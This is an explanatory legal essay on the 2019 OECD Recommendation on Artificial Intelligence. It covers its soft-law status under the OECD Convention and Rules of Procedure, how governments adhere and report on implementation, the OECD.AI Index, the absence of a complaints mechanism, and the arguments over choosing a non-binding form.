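# The Legal Status of the 2019 OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence

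## What a Recommendation of the OECD Council is in law

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based intergovernmental body in which 38 member states compare policies and agree on common standards. Its governing body is the Council, where every member has a seat and one vote. On 22 May 2019 the Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD/LEGAL/0449), which the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Recommendation contains five principles for all who build or use AI and five policy recommendations to governments, which together make up the OECD AI Principles. The Council updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the text more widely in May 2024.

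Lawyers class instruments of this kind as soft law, meaning written standards that states agree on without making them legally binding. *The Power of Persuasion*, a 2003 article on the legal effects of OECD tax guidance, reports Jan Klabbers's view that non-binding law is a contradiction in terms, and contrasts it with Grigory Tunkin's idea of a wider "juridical system" with room for semi-legal norms. The article takes no side, but notes that formally binding treaties contain many phrases such as "best efforts" and "as far as possible", so a soft instrument and a vague treaty clause can have similar wording. They differ in legal form, which for OECD instruments comes from the organisation's founding treaty.

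### Decisions and recommendations under the Convention

Article 5 of the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) gives the organisation three powers. Under Article 5(a) it may take decisions which, "except as otherwise provided, shall be binding on all the Members". Under Article 5(b) it may "make recommendations to Members", but the provision does not specify whether these are binding. Under Article 5(c) it may enter into agreements with members, other states and international organisations.

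The OECD sorts its legal instruments into five categories. Decisions bind every member that did not abstain, while Recommendations are not binding. International agreements negotiated at the OECD bind their parties. Substantive Outcome Documents are adopted by individual governments, usually at a ministerial meeting, rather than by an OECD body. The last category covers everything else, including arrangements and understandings such as the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits.

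Article 6 applies the same voting rule to decisions and recommendations. Both need the mutual agreement of all members, so one objecting government can block either, unless the members unanimously agree on another method for a special case. An abstention does not block the act, which then applies to all members except those that abstain. A member that dislikes a draft therefore has little reason to vote against it. Salzman (2012), in *The Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development's Role in International Law*, compares abstention to a reservation, which lets a state join a treaty while excluding part of it.

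Under Article 6(3), a decision does not bind a member until that member has complied with its own constitutional procedures. The commentator Joe Verhoeven doubted that this condition has much practical value, since he knew of no constitution with rules for ratifying OECD decisions. The Convention sets no equivalent condition for recommendations and doesn't need one, because a recommendation creates no obligation that a parliament would have to approve.

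Ault (2009), then a senior adviser at the OECD's tax centre, reports in *Reflections on the Role of the OECD in Developing International Tax Norms* that the Council seldom uses Decisions and that the Recommendation is its most frequent act. Some Decisions are technical, such as one revising the schemes for certifying seed in international trade, which is listed in an OECD update on standard-setting in 2024 and 2025 published by Austria's Federal Chancellery. The same update lists new Recommendations on information integrity and on public administrative services.

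The Council can also combine a Decision and a Recommendation in one document. As Salzman describes it, the 1984 Decision-Recommendation on hazardous waste obliged members to ensure that countries affected by a shipment received "adequate and timely" information, but only recommended the principle that importing and transit states should consent beforehand. An act's title still needs checking, because Salzman gives the 1972 act on the polluter-pays principle as an example of a Decision, while his footnote gives its title as a Recommendation. Although Decisions are binding, he calls it "exceedingly rare" for one to provide sanctions for non-compliance.

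### What the Rules of Procedure add

The OECD's Rules of Procedure, rather than the Convention, set out what members should do with a recommendation once the Council has made it. Rules 18 to 20 deal with the organisation's acts. Under Rule 18(b), in the 2013 edition, the Council submits a Recommendation to the members so that they may implement it "if they consider it opportune". *The Power of Persuasion* nonetheless infers from Rule 18 that members have a small duty to examine whether the recommended measures are opportune.

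The OECD now describes its Recommendations in stronger terms than Rule 18(b), which leaves each government free to decide whether to act. It says they "represent a political commitment to the principles they contain" and that adherents, meaning the members and any non-members that have formally joined, are expected to do their best to implement them. Ault goes further and describes a country's "strong political commitment" to follow the Recommendation in its domestic policy.

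The two descriptions are compatible only if law and politics are kept separate. A government that decides not to implement a Recommendation has broken no rule, though its peers may fairly be disappointed and tell it so. The newer description, "political commitment", comes from the explanatory pages that the OECD prints around the AI Recommendation, under a notice that such additional material does not necessarily reflect the official views of member countries. The phrase does not appear in the text that the Council adopted. It is therefore good evidence of how the OECD understands its own instruments, but weaker evidence of what any particular government promised in May 2019.

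Rule 20(b) does not make Recommendations binding, even though it contains the words "remain binding" and belongs to a set of rules that governs both Recommendations and Decisions. The Rules rank below the Convention, which gives binding force to decisions but not to recommendations, and Rule 18(b) leaves implementation to each member's judgement. The word "remain" also presupposes that the act is already binding. The phrase does give some support to the view that Council acts do not lose force over time or when a government changes.

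Part of the 2013 edition is out of date. Its appendix reprinted a resolution on the OECD's governance, and the OECD's *Résolutions du Conseil sur la gouvernance de l'Organisation* (2015) record that the Council repealed and replaced that resolution's chapters on decision-making on 17 December 2014. However, the OECD's *Internal Rules and Regulations*, a page of texts in force, still lists the Rules of Procedure separately, as covering the adoption and implementation of the organisation's acts. A Council resolution of July 2022 on partnerships (revised text in OECD (2022)) also cites Rules 1, 8 and 9 as provisions in force. The Rules as a body therefore survived the 2014 reform. Rules 18 to 20 probably survived with them, although a citation of three other rules is weak evidence that their wording has not been amended since.

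### How the AI text shows its form

The drafting of the AI text also indicates its legal status. The preamble opens by citing Article 5(b) of the Convention. The Council "recommends" that adherents promote and implement the principles, "calls on" AI actors to do the same, and "invites" non-adhering governments to take due account of the text and adhere to it. The ten provisions use "should" and never "shall". Some of the wording is weaker still, as where governments "should consider" long-term public investment in research.

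In the Recommendation's only command, the Council "instructs" its Digital Policy Committee, the committee of government delegates responsible for the text, to continue its work on AI and report back. This fits the general law. *The Power of Persuasion* treats it as fairly undisputed that a recommendation binds the organisation that issued it, and its organs, even where it binds no member.

Paragraph 2.3(b) shows how much freedom the drafting leaves. "Governments should review and adapt, as appropriate, their policy and regulatory frameworks", it begins, and it goes on to add assessment mechanisms, all as they apply to AI systems and with the aim of encouraging innovation and competition for trustworthy AI. A government reading that sentence has at least four layers of discretion:

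- The sentence stands in a Recommendation, so under Rule 18(b) the government may decide that implementing it is not opportune.
- The verb is "should".
- "As appropriate" lets the government judge whether its frameworks need adapting, and how far.
- The content is open. The paragraph names no law to review, no deadline, no minimum result and no body to check the outcome.

A text's legal form usually matches its verbs, but a non-binding text can use mandatory language without becoming binding, as *The Power of Persuasion* points out. The choice of words still has an effect, because states expect less compliance with a provision phrased as advice. Some of the loose wording may result from the need for unanimity. Ault recalls a delegate's joke that when one country says the world is flat and another says it is round, the OECD reports a consensus that the world is an attractive shape. Paragraph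 2.3(b) has more substance than that, since it tells governments to look at their existing rules, but it would be hard to draft a sentence on regulation that fewer governments could object to.

If the Council had put the same words into a Decision, the first layer would disappear. Every member that had not abstained would have a legal duty once it had met its constitutional requirements, and a government that never reviewed its rules could be in breach of an international obligation. Other members could then invoke state responsibility, the body of law under which a state answers for such breaches. They cannot do so when a member ignores a Recommendation. A government could still argue that "should" imposes no duty even inside a binding act, so careful drafters would presumably replace it with "shall". The other two layers would remain, so a government that reviewed its laws, found them adequate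 and changed nothing would have complied in full.

A Decision would therefore add only a legal duty to carry out a review, with no particular result required and, on past practice, no sanction. It would also have a disadvantage, because Decisions under Article 5(a) bind members, and the non-members that have joined the Recommendation would need a separate agreement to be bound as well.

### Companies

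Much of the Recommendation concerns private conduct. Principles 1.2 to 1.5 set out what "AI actors" should do about human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. The OECD defines AI actors as those who play an active role in the life cycle of an AI system, including the organisations and individuals that deploy or operate one. A company that sells a hiring tool fits this definition, but the Recommendation does not bind it. Article 5(b) provides for recommendations to members, and companies are not members. The Council also could not create duties for companies in national law by "calling on" them to act.

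The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which are also addressed to business, are a comparable case. According to *The Power of Persuasion*, a company cannot be prosecuted in a domestic court for disregarding them, because a state must first turn such a text into national law. Judges may still refer to a non-binding text when they interpret binding rules. Where a principle repeats an existing legal duty, for instance on discrimination or data protection, the company remains bound by that duty.

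### Must members at least consider it?

The most developed argument that a Recommendation has some legal effect on members comes from tax law. The OECD publishes a Model Tax Convention, a template for bilateral treaties to avoid taxing the same income twice, and a Commentary on how to interpret it. The Council has recommended both to members. National courts often rely on the Commentary, which led tax lawyers to ask what authority a mere recommendation could have.

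*The Power of Persuasion* argues from the OECD Convention that members must give recommendations serious consideration. The Convention is a treaty, which states must perform in good faith, and it provides for recommendations as one of the organisation's means of action. A member that denied all recommendations any effect would defeat the other members' legitimate expectations and hamper the organisation's work. A systematic refusal to consider recommendations may therefore breach the Convention. The article finds a parallel in the *Grimaldi* case, where the European Court of Justice held that national courts must take the European Community's non-binding recommendations into consideration when deciding disputes.

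The article also reports objections. Ignaz Seidl-Hohenveldern warned that the doctrine of implied powers cannot turn an organisation's weak instruments into strong ones; any implied power must be necessary. Henry Schermers and Niels Blokker denied that a vote for a recommendation is an undertaking to follow it, since members vote as parts of the organisation and not as contracting parties. Some governments may vote yes precisely because the text does not bind them. The article's own material provides a further argument against it. The International Labour Organization's constitution, unlike the OECD Convention, expressly obliges members to bring recommendations before their competent authorities, which suggests that states know how to write a duty of consideration when they want one.

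These objections defeat any attempt to derive a duty to implement recommendations. They are weaker against a duty to consider them, which Rule 18 supports, but that duty requires so little that it hardly strengthens the instrument. The threshold for breach is also very high, because the argument applies to a state that refuses to consider recommendations at all. A government whose officials read one and then shelved it would not be in breach.

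That modest core carries over to AI because it rests on OECD membership, not on anything specific to tax. Much of the Commentary's authority does not carry over, because it comes from the link to binding treaty text that states have copied from the Model and that courts have to interpret. The AI Recommendation has no comparable set of treaties based on it. In tax matters, states also enter reservations and observations on points they dispute, so silence on a point can count as some evidence of agreement. Judges and officials have no such record for the AI Recommendation, and its provisions are far less precise.

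The good-faith argument does not apply to states outside the OECD, because they have made no promise under the Convention that they must perform in good faith. A non-member could bind itself by formally accepting a recommendation as law, which international lawyers treat as a unilateral act with legal consequences. But joining an instrument that the OECD labels "not legally binding" is not such an acceptance.

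## How governments adhere and how implementation is reported

The Council addressed the Recommendation to its adherents, which include both OECD members and non-members. Members adhere through the Council's vote, while non-members must ask to adhere.

### Joining as a member and as a non-member

The Recommendation applied to every OECD member that did not abstain on 22 May 2019, without signature or ratification. In a 2020 print of the instrument, the OECD explains that members which do not intend to implement a Recommendation usually abstain, although the law does not require them to. A vote in favour is therefore some evidence of a government's intentions, but weaker evidence than a signature would be, since abstaining is only a custom. The print lists all 36 countries that belonged to the OECD in May 2019 as adherents, so it seems that none of them abstained. In the same print, the OECD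 says that Recommendations have "great moral force" and that adherents are expected to do their "utmost" to implement them fully. The current wording, under which adherents will "do their best", is slightly weaker.

Non-members join by taking up the invitation to adhere in paragraph VII of the Recommendation. OECD's *Standard-Setting Review* (2021) gives the organisation's own account of what happens next, and it is short:

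1. The government submits a request to adhere.
2. The OECD consults the committee responsible for the instrument, which for AI is the Digital Policy Committee.
3. The OECD notifies its External Relations Committee, where members discuss dealings with non-members.
4. The new adherent's name goes into the online Compendium of OECD Legal Instruments.

The Review does not describe a separate Council vote on each request. The Council probably does not need one for the AI Recommendation, because it already invited all non-members to adhere when it adopted paragraph VII.

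For binding instruments and several Recommendations, the OECD carries out a technical review of the applicant, which can demand substantial legal changes. Brazil, for example, applied to join the Codes of Liberalisation, which are binding Decisions on capital movements and services. According to the OECD's *Standard-Setting Progress Report* (2020), Brazil changed its laws and regulations in 2019 to remove the limit on foreign equity in its airlines and to ease foreign entry into banking and reinsurance. The AI Recommendation sets no comparable test, and an applicant needs no AI law, national strategy or supervisory body. Adherence on its own is therefore weak evidence that a government has changed anything.

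Non-members often adhere to OECD instruments. OECD's *The Secretary-General's Report to Ministers on Global Relations* (2021) counted 868 instances across all OECD instruments, including 74 non-member parties to the convention on mutual assistance in tax matters and 38 non-member adherents to a declaration on small businesses. The AI Recommendation has far fewer non-member adherents.

### From 42 adherents to 48

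| Date | OECD members | Other states | European Union | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 36 | 6 | no | 42 |
| 2020 | 36 | 8 | no | 44 |
| December 2023 | 38 | 8 | no | 46 |
| After the May 2024 revision | 38 | 8 | yes | 47 |
| June 2025 | 38 | 9 | yes | 48 |

AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the initial number of adherents as 42. Agence Europe breaks this down into 36 OECD members and six non-members: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Malta and Ukraine had joined by the time of the 2020 print. Colombia and Costa Rica then became OECD members, which did not change the total. Egypt and Singapore brought the total to 46, a figure that White & Case's *AI Watch* dates to July 2021.

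In 2019 the principles had the "backing" of the European Commission, according to AIhub, but the European Union was not an adherent, and neither were its member states Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus. The Commission planned to declare the EU's adherence at the OECD ministerial meeting of 2-3 May 2024, when the Council adopted the revised text. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, written after that meeting, counts 47 adhering jurisdictions, including the EU. That is one more than the 46 of December 2023, so the EU's adherence did not bring in the three member states.

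Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) places it among ten non-member states that have adopted the text, but Saudi Arabia and the eight earlier non-member states make nine. The newspaper may have counted the EU as a state, or a tenth country may have joined with less publicity. The table's total of 48 includes only adherents that can be named.

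In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies, welcomed the G20 AI Principles, which draw on the Recommendation. China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa belong to the G20 but are not among the named adherents. By welcoming the principles, these five countries gave political support without accepting the expectation that comes with adhering to the Recommendation. In 2020 G20 digital ministers went a little further, and each committed to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", which lets each government choose its own measures. Saudi Arabia, which chaired the G20 that year, adhered to the Recommendation five years later.

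The other group is the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that combined its work with the OECD's in July 2024. The OECD says GPAI has had 46 member countries since February 2026, which is close enough to the number of adherents that the two groups can be confused. India, Serbia and Senegal are GPAI members but not named adherents, while Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine are adherents that the OECD does not list as GPAI members. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI* reports that new entrants must now show their commitment by adhering to the Recommendation. Adherence can therefore help a non-member join GPAI, as Saudi Arabia did eight months after it adhered.

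### Candidates for OECD membership

A country that wants to join the OECD itself faces much closer scrutiny. The Council first decides by consensus to open discussions, then approves a roadmap that names the committees which will review the candidate. According to *Accession to the OECD*, a guide by the advisory group Business at OECD, the candidate then submits an "Initial Memorandum" assessing itself against all the OECD's legal instruments, and the committees examine its laws and policies over several years. They report to the Council, which decides whether to invite the country to join.

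Costa Rica went through this process. The 2020 print of the AI Recommendation lists it as a non-member adherent. The Council invited it to join the OECD in May 2020, and it is now a member. The OECD credits the process with "transformational reforms" in Costa Rica's rules on bribery, state-owned enterprises, banking and statistics. The absence of AI from that list is unsurprising, because the Recommendation was only a year old when the invitation came and Costa Rica had already adhered to it. The case supports the OECD's claim that accession is the most effective way to secure a country's commitment to its standards in general, but it provides little evidence about AI.

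Accession to the OECD also gives some governments a reason to adhere early. Of the six countries that the OECD listed as prospective members in 2021, Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Romania had already adhered to the AI Recommendation. Bulgaria and Croatia had not, but a candidate's self-assessment covers every OECD instrument in force, so both would still have to address the Recommendation.

### The duty to report

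The *Standard-Setting Progress Report* makes adhering governments responsible for implementing the Recommendation, with help from OECD staff. Adherents have no duty to report on their implementation. The Council "instructs" the Digital Policy Committee, which is made up of the governments' own delegates, to do so, and only "invites" adherents to disseminate the text.

The Council changed the committee's instructions when it revised the Recommendation:

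- The 2019 clause told the committee to "monitor" implementation and to report within five years of adoption "and regularly thereafter".
- The 2024 clause tells the committee, through its Working Party on AI Governance, to report on implementation, dissemination and continued relevance within five years of the revision and "at least every ten years thereafter".

The Council adopted the revision on 3 May 2024, so the next report is due by 3 May 2029, and the one after that could come as late as 2039. The new clause is firmer than the old one in that it replaces "regularly", which set no outer limit. But it no longer expressly requires the committee to monitor implementation, which makes it weaker in that respect. The committee must still provide a forum for exchanging experience with implementation, and it can hardly report on implementation without following it.

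The ten-year interval comes from a model clause that the OECD says it began using in January 2019, which requires a report within five years and every ten years after that. Accession reviews that began in 2007 had shown the OECD that many of its instruments were out of date, and during the reform that followed, it found cases in which no committee had reported to the Council for many years. The *Standard-Setting Progress Report* states that all Recommendations adopted since 2019 contain a maximum interval, but the May 2019 text of the AI Recommendation set none after the first five years, requiring reports only "regularly thereafter".

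In practice, most committees have chosen five years for later reports too, and the OECD considers a short interval particularly important in "cutting-edge areas" where an instrument may need updating. The AI Recommendation now has the longer default, which is odd because it needed two revisions in its first five years. However, the clause sets only a minimum frequency, and the committee must also take stock of all its instruments when its mandate comes up for renewal every five years.

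### The 2024 report to Council

The committee reported to Council about four weeks before its first deadline. Its report (OECD, 2024), dated 24 April 2024, concludes that adherents are implementing the Recommendation and that the text remains "fit for purpose overall". It also proposes the changes that the Council adopted nine days later.

Most of the evidence of implementation comes from the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website that the OECD launched in February 2020 to collect data on AI and AI policy. Twice a year the OECD invites a contact point in each participating jurisdiction to fill in a structured survey on national and regional policies, including details such as budgets and target groups. The answers go into a public database, which in January 2024 held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The 46 adherents and the EU had reported 850 of these. The other 170 came from governments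 that had not adhered to the Recommendation, so an entry in the database doesn't imply adherence. The committee also approved two interim stocktakes, in 2021 and 2023, which drew examples from similar material.

Of the 46 adherents, the committee counted 41 that had a national AI strategy and three that were preparing one. Few countries had such a strategy in 2017. The committee compared the strategies with the OECD AI Principles and found that most covered all five policy recommendations, with research funding and skills among the priorities. In its view, the "wealth of policy initiatives" demonstrated the adherents' commitment.

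Governments choose what to enter in the survey, and a research programme counts as an initiative even if it has no connection to the Recommendation. A scholarship scheme and a national regulatory framework can each count as one entry in the total. The figures therefore show that adherents are active in AI policy and willing to report it to the OECD, but not how far any one government has carried out a given provision.

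The committee circulated a questionnaire to delegates of the Working Party on AI Governance in December 2023 to learn about difficulties. According to the notes under its two charts, 17 respondents chose the main opportunities that generative AI offers their country, and seven chose the main risks. Even if every respondent was an adherent, these are only 37% and 15% of the 46 adherents. According to the accompanying text, however, "most Adherents" saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks. If that claim is based on the same replies as the chart, it covers at most seven governments.

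The written answers are more useful than the charts because they contain criticism that the governments had no obvious reason to invent. Most respondents reported benefits from adhering, such as guidance for national policy and closer alignment with other countries. But some found the principles too general to turn easily into "practical, actionable measures", and some lacked the technical knowledge or the money. Several thought the principles might not be enough to address AI risks without regulation. Some asked the OECD to set up ways to monitor and report on progress, including benchmarking, which suggests that they did not consider the existing survey adequate.

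The committee also found that few adherents had ways to monitor and evaluate their national strategies, and that efforts to track AI's effect on the labour market appeared "limited to date". Some respondents gave no examples of publicising the principles at home, although the Council had invited all adherents to do so.

### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD has since built a tool that partly provides the benchmarking those governments wanted. The OECD.AI Index, with data last updated on 19 February 2026, combines indicators of national AI policies, institutions and conditions into a composite measure. It has five components, one for each of the Recommendation's five policy recommendations to governments, and each component has sub-components measured by one or more indicators. Component scores run from 0 to 1. An expert group met eight times over two years to help develop the method, and the OECD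 presented the work to the Working Party on AI Governance five times. The Index is part of a wider trend, as OECD (2025) reports that committees are increasingly using indicators and surveys to assess how far adherents have aligned their policies with OECD instruments.

The Index includes only OECD members, so Brazil, Singapore and the other non-member adherents have no scores, although the OECD intends to add them as comparable data become available. None of the five components corresponds to the Recommendation's principles for AI actors, on matters such as transparency, safety and accountability, so a country could score well on research funding and skills even if companies operating there ignored those principles.

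The OECD also cautions that it does not intend the Index as a country ranking or as "an absolute measure of implementation", and it advises care in comparing years because the indicators may change. Users may overlook these limits. A chart note to a March 2026 speech by Philip Lane, the European Central Bank's chief economist, which the OECD quotes on its website, describes the Index as one that "assesses countries' implementation" of the Recommendation. The description is fair if it means relative strengths among members. A score of 0.8 would not mean that a government had carried out four-fifths of the Recommendation, since the text sets no end point for measuring that.

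### The lack of a complaints procedure

Neither the survey nor the Index lets anyone outside government challenge what an adherent has reported. The Recommendation provides no procedure for a citizen, a company or another state to complain that an adherent has failed to implement it. OECD committees use peer reviews, in which governments examine one another's records, for subjects such as bribery, tax and statistics. For AI, the 2024 report mentions only two forthcoming country reviews, of Germany and Egypt.

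The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises show that a non-binding text can have a complaints procedure. Governments that adhere to the Guidelines set up National Contact Points, which promote them and handle cases about companies accused of disregarding them. The officials who answer the AI survey are also called national contact points, but they have no such function. According to the OECD, 49 governments had established a National Contact Point by October 2020, and complainants had filed more than 30 cases since May 2019. Of the cases concluded in that period, five ended in an agreement between the parties and eight in recommendations to the company. Each case required someone to examine a particular company's conduct, which nobody does under the AI Recommendation.

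The OECD partly connected the two systems on 19 February 2026, when it published guidance on due diligence for responsible AI. Due diligence here means the steps a company takes to identify, prevent and account for harm connected with its business. Respondents to the December 2023 questionnaire had asked for such guidance, and under the revised principle 1.5, AI actors were already expected to "adopt responsible business conduct". AlgeriaTech describes the document as a non-binding but authoritative interpretation under both the Guidelines and the OECD AI Principles. The guidance covers multinationals that supply inputs to AI systems, develop models or build AI into their products.

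The guidance could therefore help a National Contact Point decide what the Guidelines require of a company that, for example, sells a hiring tool without checking it for bias. A complaint would still have to allege that a company breached the Guidelines, and any outcome would depend largely on that company's cooperation. Nobody can bring a case before a National Contact Point because an adherent has neglected the five policy recommendations, which are for governments to carry out.

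## Why governments chose a non-binding form, and the arguments over that choice

The OECD settled on the form of the Recommendation before anyone had drafted its principles. In May 2018 the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, since renamed the Digital Policy Committee, agreed to set up a group of experts on AI. According to the OECD's history of the instrument, the group was to scope principles "with a view to developing a draft Recommendation in the course of 2019". The experts first met four months later, so they did not really choose between a binding and a non-binding text.

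### The drafting timetable

The group had more than 50 members from government, business, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, the last time at the World Government Summit in Dubai. The experts scoped the principles, worked out a common understanding of what an AI system is, and described the stages of its life cycle. The committee used the experts' final document to draft a Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14-15 March 2019. The Council adopted it on 22 May, about a year after the committee started the work.

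No proposal for a binding Decision appears in the OECD's history of the drafting, in the American statements of May 2019 or in press coverage of the adoption. OECD committees meet in private, so a delegate could have raised the idea without it appearing in any public record. Officials gave some reasons for the non-binding form when they discussed the text, but other reasons are only inferences.

### Reasons on the record and reasons inferred

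The OECD's stated reasons were flexibility, influence and reach. It wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time" in a fast-moving field. In a press release republished by AIhub, it conceded that OECD principles are not legally binding but called those in other policy areas "highly influential". Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, said that "our ambition goes far beyond our membership", as quoted in National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019). These remarks explain why the OECD was content with a non-binding text, but not why it passed over a Decision.

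Michael Kratsios, President Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, gave a speech at the OECD on the eve of adoption. He said the Recommendation called for "flexible, light touch policy environments" and warned against "a rush to impose onerous and duplicative regulations", according to the text reproduced by LittleSis, a database on powerful people and organisations. Alexander (2019), in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, explained the choice of venue on behalf of the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. She wrote that OECD members share democratic values and a commitment to innovation, so the United States could "continue to promote a pro-innovation agenda" there. An OECD official told National Observer that Washington also wanted some control over international agreements on technology, and worried that Europeans had become the world's rule-setters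 since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

This evidence shows that the United States opposed early regulation, but not that it opposed binding international law. A Decision could in principle have obliged governments to keep their rules light. It is still reasonable to infer that the United States would have resisted one, since the administration had announced that the country would withdraw from the Paris climate agreement. Under the OECD's consensus rule, an American objection alone could have blocked a Decision.

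The OECD's habit of using Recommendations probably mattered as much. Between May 2024 and June 2025 the Council adopted 15 new or updated instruments, by the OECD's count. Only four Recommendations and one declaration were new. The four Decisions all updated older acts, on seed, fruit and vegetables, tractors and waste. These figures come from after the AI Recommendation, but Ault described the same preference for Recommendations in 2009. A committee taking up a new subject in 2018 would have needed a special reason to ask for another kind of instrument.

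Business influence may also help explain the non-binding form. In slides on how business actors shaped the OECD AI Principles, McNeil includes "resisting hard law" among the ideas at work. USCIB (2019), an American business association whose members sat in the expert group, welcomed the principles and stressed that they "are not prescriptive". But the committee had named the form before the expert group existed, so lobbying inside the group cannot explain it. Companies may have had influence earlier, through their standing advisory body at the OECD, though that is conjecture.

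### The case for a soft text

Theorists of soft law judge how soft a rule is by how binding it is, how precise it is, and how far states delegate its interpretation and enforcement to a third party. The AI Recommendation is soft in all three respects. Governments could have kept it non-binding but made it harder in other respects, as they did with the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which are non-binding but have a complaints procedure.

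The theory also gives reasons for choosing a soft agreement. It is easier to reach and intrudes less on sovereignty. States that merely need a common reference point will follow one without being forced. If punishing a breach would hurt both sides, they may accept more breaches in exchange for fewer damaging disputes. If they doubt that a rule will suit future conditions, they may want to keep their freedom to depart from it. The harm caused by punishment explains little here, since even the OECD's binding Decisions hardly ever carry sanctions. The need for a common reference point fits the definition of an AI system, which governments gain from sharing whatever rules they attach to it. Uncertainty about the future fits nearly everything else in the Recommendation, since it was hard to predict in 2019 how AI would develop.

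Defenders of the non-binding form have a fair case on speed. A year is a short time for 42 governments to reach agreement, and the Council of Europe opened its binding convention on AI for signature only in September 2024. But the OECD had been working on AI since 2016, and non-binding texts can also be slow. The OECD first took an interest in privacy and cross-border data flows in 1969, held a seminar in 1974 and a symposium in 1977, and then convened experts, but its *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy*, usually called the Privacy Guidelines, did not appear until 1980.

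Openness to non-members is a better argument, because a Decision could have bound only members, while six other governments joined the Recommendation on the first day. A 2019 opinion article in The Hill credited the principles with uniting countries across regions, including the United States, at a time of "relative aversion to international agreements". Non-members could join the finished text, but *Shaping the Future of AI*, from the development research programme K4D, objects that the OECD gives low- and middle-income countries no forum for negotiation. It considers UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, more influential because 193 states have signed up to its recommendations. The paper overstates its point by calling every OECD member a high-income country, which Mexico and Colombia are not, but most poorer countries had no seat on the Council that adopted the text.

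A non-binding text also lets governments name values on which they differ. Principle 1.2 lists social justice and internationally recognised labour rights. Kratsios's own list of the democratic principles that the text reaffirms included intellectual property and "free, fair, and reciprocal markets". Two governments with different labour laws could both vote for the Recommendation and each describe it at home in its own way. A court applying a binding version would have had to decide what social justice requires of, say, a hiring tool, and governments that foresaw this would probably have fought over the phrase or deleted it. Even without that risk, the wording took some bargaining. Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital economy policy division, said the Americans made compromises throughout. Such broad wording is also vague. Fortune (2019) called the principles "mostly fluffy stuff",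 though it said the United States was "undeniably" better off inside such frameworks than outside them.

### The 2023 definition as a test of flexibility

The 2019 text defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition was a poor fit for systems that generate text or images. On 16 October 2023, the committee and its Working Party on AI Governance approved a new definition in joint session. The Council adopted it on 8 November, and no parliament had to ratify the change. The new definition allows objectives to be "explicit or implicit", includes "content" among the outputs, and allows for systems that continue to adapt after deployment.

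The 23 days cover only the final stage, not any time officials spent drafting. Amending a treaty can take years, because the parties usually have to accept the change one by one. But the Council could have amended a Decision by the same vote, as it did four times in 2024-25, although some members might then have had to complete constitutional procedures at home. The episode is therefore good evidence that an OECD act is faster to amend than a treaty, but much weaker evidence that a Recommendation is faster to amend than a Decision.

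Meyer (2009), in *Soft Law as Delegation*, argues that soft law makes it easier to change rules when any state could veto a formal amendment. Because departing from a non-binding rule carries a lower penalty, a state with a strong interest in the subject can try a different rule on its own, and the change may leave everyone better off. At the OECD, any member can block a formal revision because the Council acts by consensus, but an adherent that considers the definition of an AI system outdated can legislate a different one without breaching anything. Meyer accepts that this trades some equality between states for more efficient rules. The OECD's own revision process is also unequal, since non-member adherents such as Brazil and Singapore had no vote when the Council rewrote a definition they had signed up to.

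Being easy to revise is also little advantage if governments leave the text unchanged. The Council first amended the Privacy Guidelines in 2013, 33 years after adopting them and after several years of preparatory work.

### The Privacy Guidelines as precedent

The OECD nonetheless presents the Privacy Guidelines as proof that non-binding texts work. In a 2019 press release, it said they underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia, and National Observer says they laid the groundwork for the GDPR. In a 2021 review, the OECD found that every adherent that answered its questionnaire had privacy legislation and an authority to enforce it.

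Those results cannot show how much the Guidelines caused. They cover only the governments that replied, four decades later, and many OECD members belong to the EU, whose law requires them to have a data protection authority. The Guidelines may well have influenced that law, but if so, they spread partly through binding law.

The Privacy Guidelines are also more demanding than the AI Recommendation. Under their current version, governments should "adopt laws protecting privacy", set up enforcement authorities, provide sanctions and remedies, and publish details of how they observe the Guidelines. The closest provision in the AI Recommendation is paragraph 2.3(b), which recommends that governments review and adapt their frameworks "as appropriate". The Guidelines are therefore a better precedent for the non-binding form than for the content governments agreed in 2019, since they show that a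 non-binding text can recommend binding national laws.

Salzman describes a different way for soft law to become binding. He writes that members generally use a Recommendation to argue for a policy at home or as a precursor to a Decision, and that OECD texts can also serve as a basis for treaties made elsewhere. The OECD's 1984 and 1986 acts on hazardous waste became a template for the 1989 Basel Convention, a global treaty. Unlike the AI Recommendation, though, those acts already contained binding duties. Scandals, most famously the shipment of 18,000 barrels of Italian waste to Koko, Nigeria, also helped the negotiations.

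### The missing remedy

Advocates of binding rules focus on the people AI systems harm. A Council of Europe paper on AI at work argues that without strong explainability requirements and "effective redress mechanisms, workers cannot exercise their rights". It cites a 2020 resolution of the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly on the lack of legal safeguards for workers subject to AI-based decisions. The paper criticises a gap in the Council of Europe's own human rights framework, but its argument applies at least as strongly to the OECD Recommendation. Under principle 1.3, AI actors should give people the information they need to challenge an output. If a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool doesn't receive that information, the Recommendation gives them nowhere to complain.

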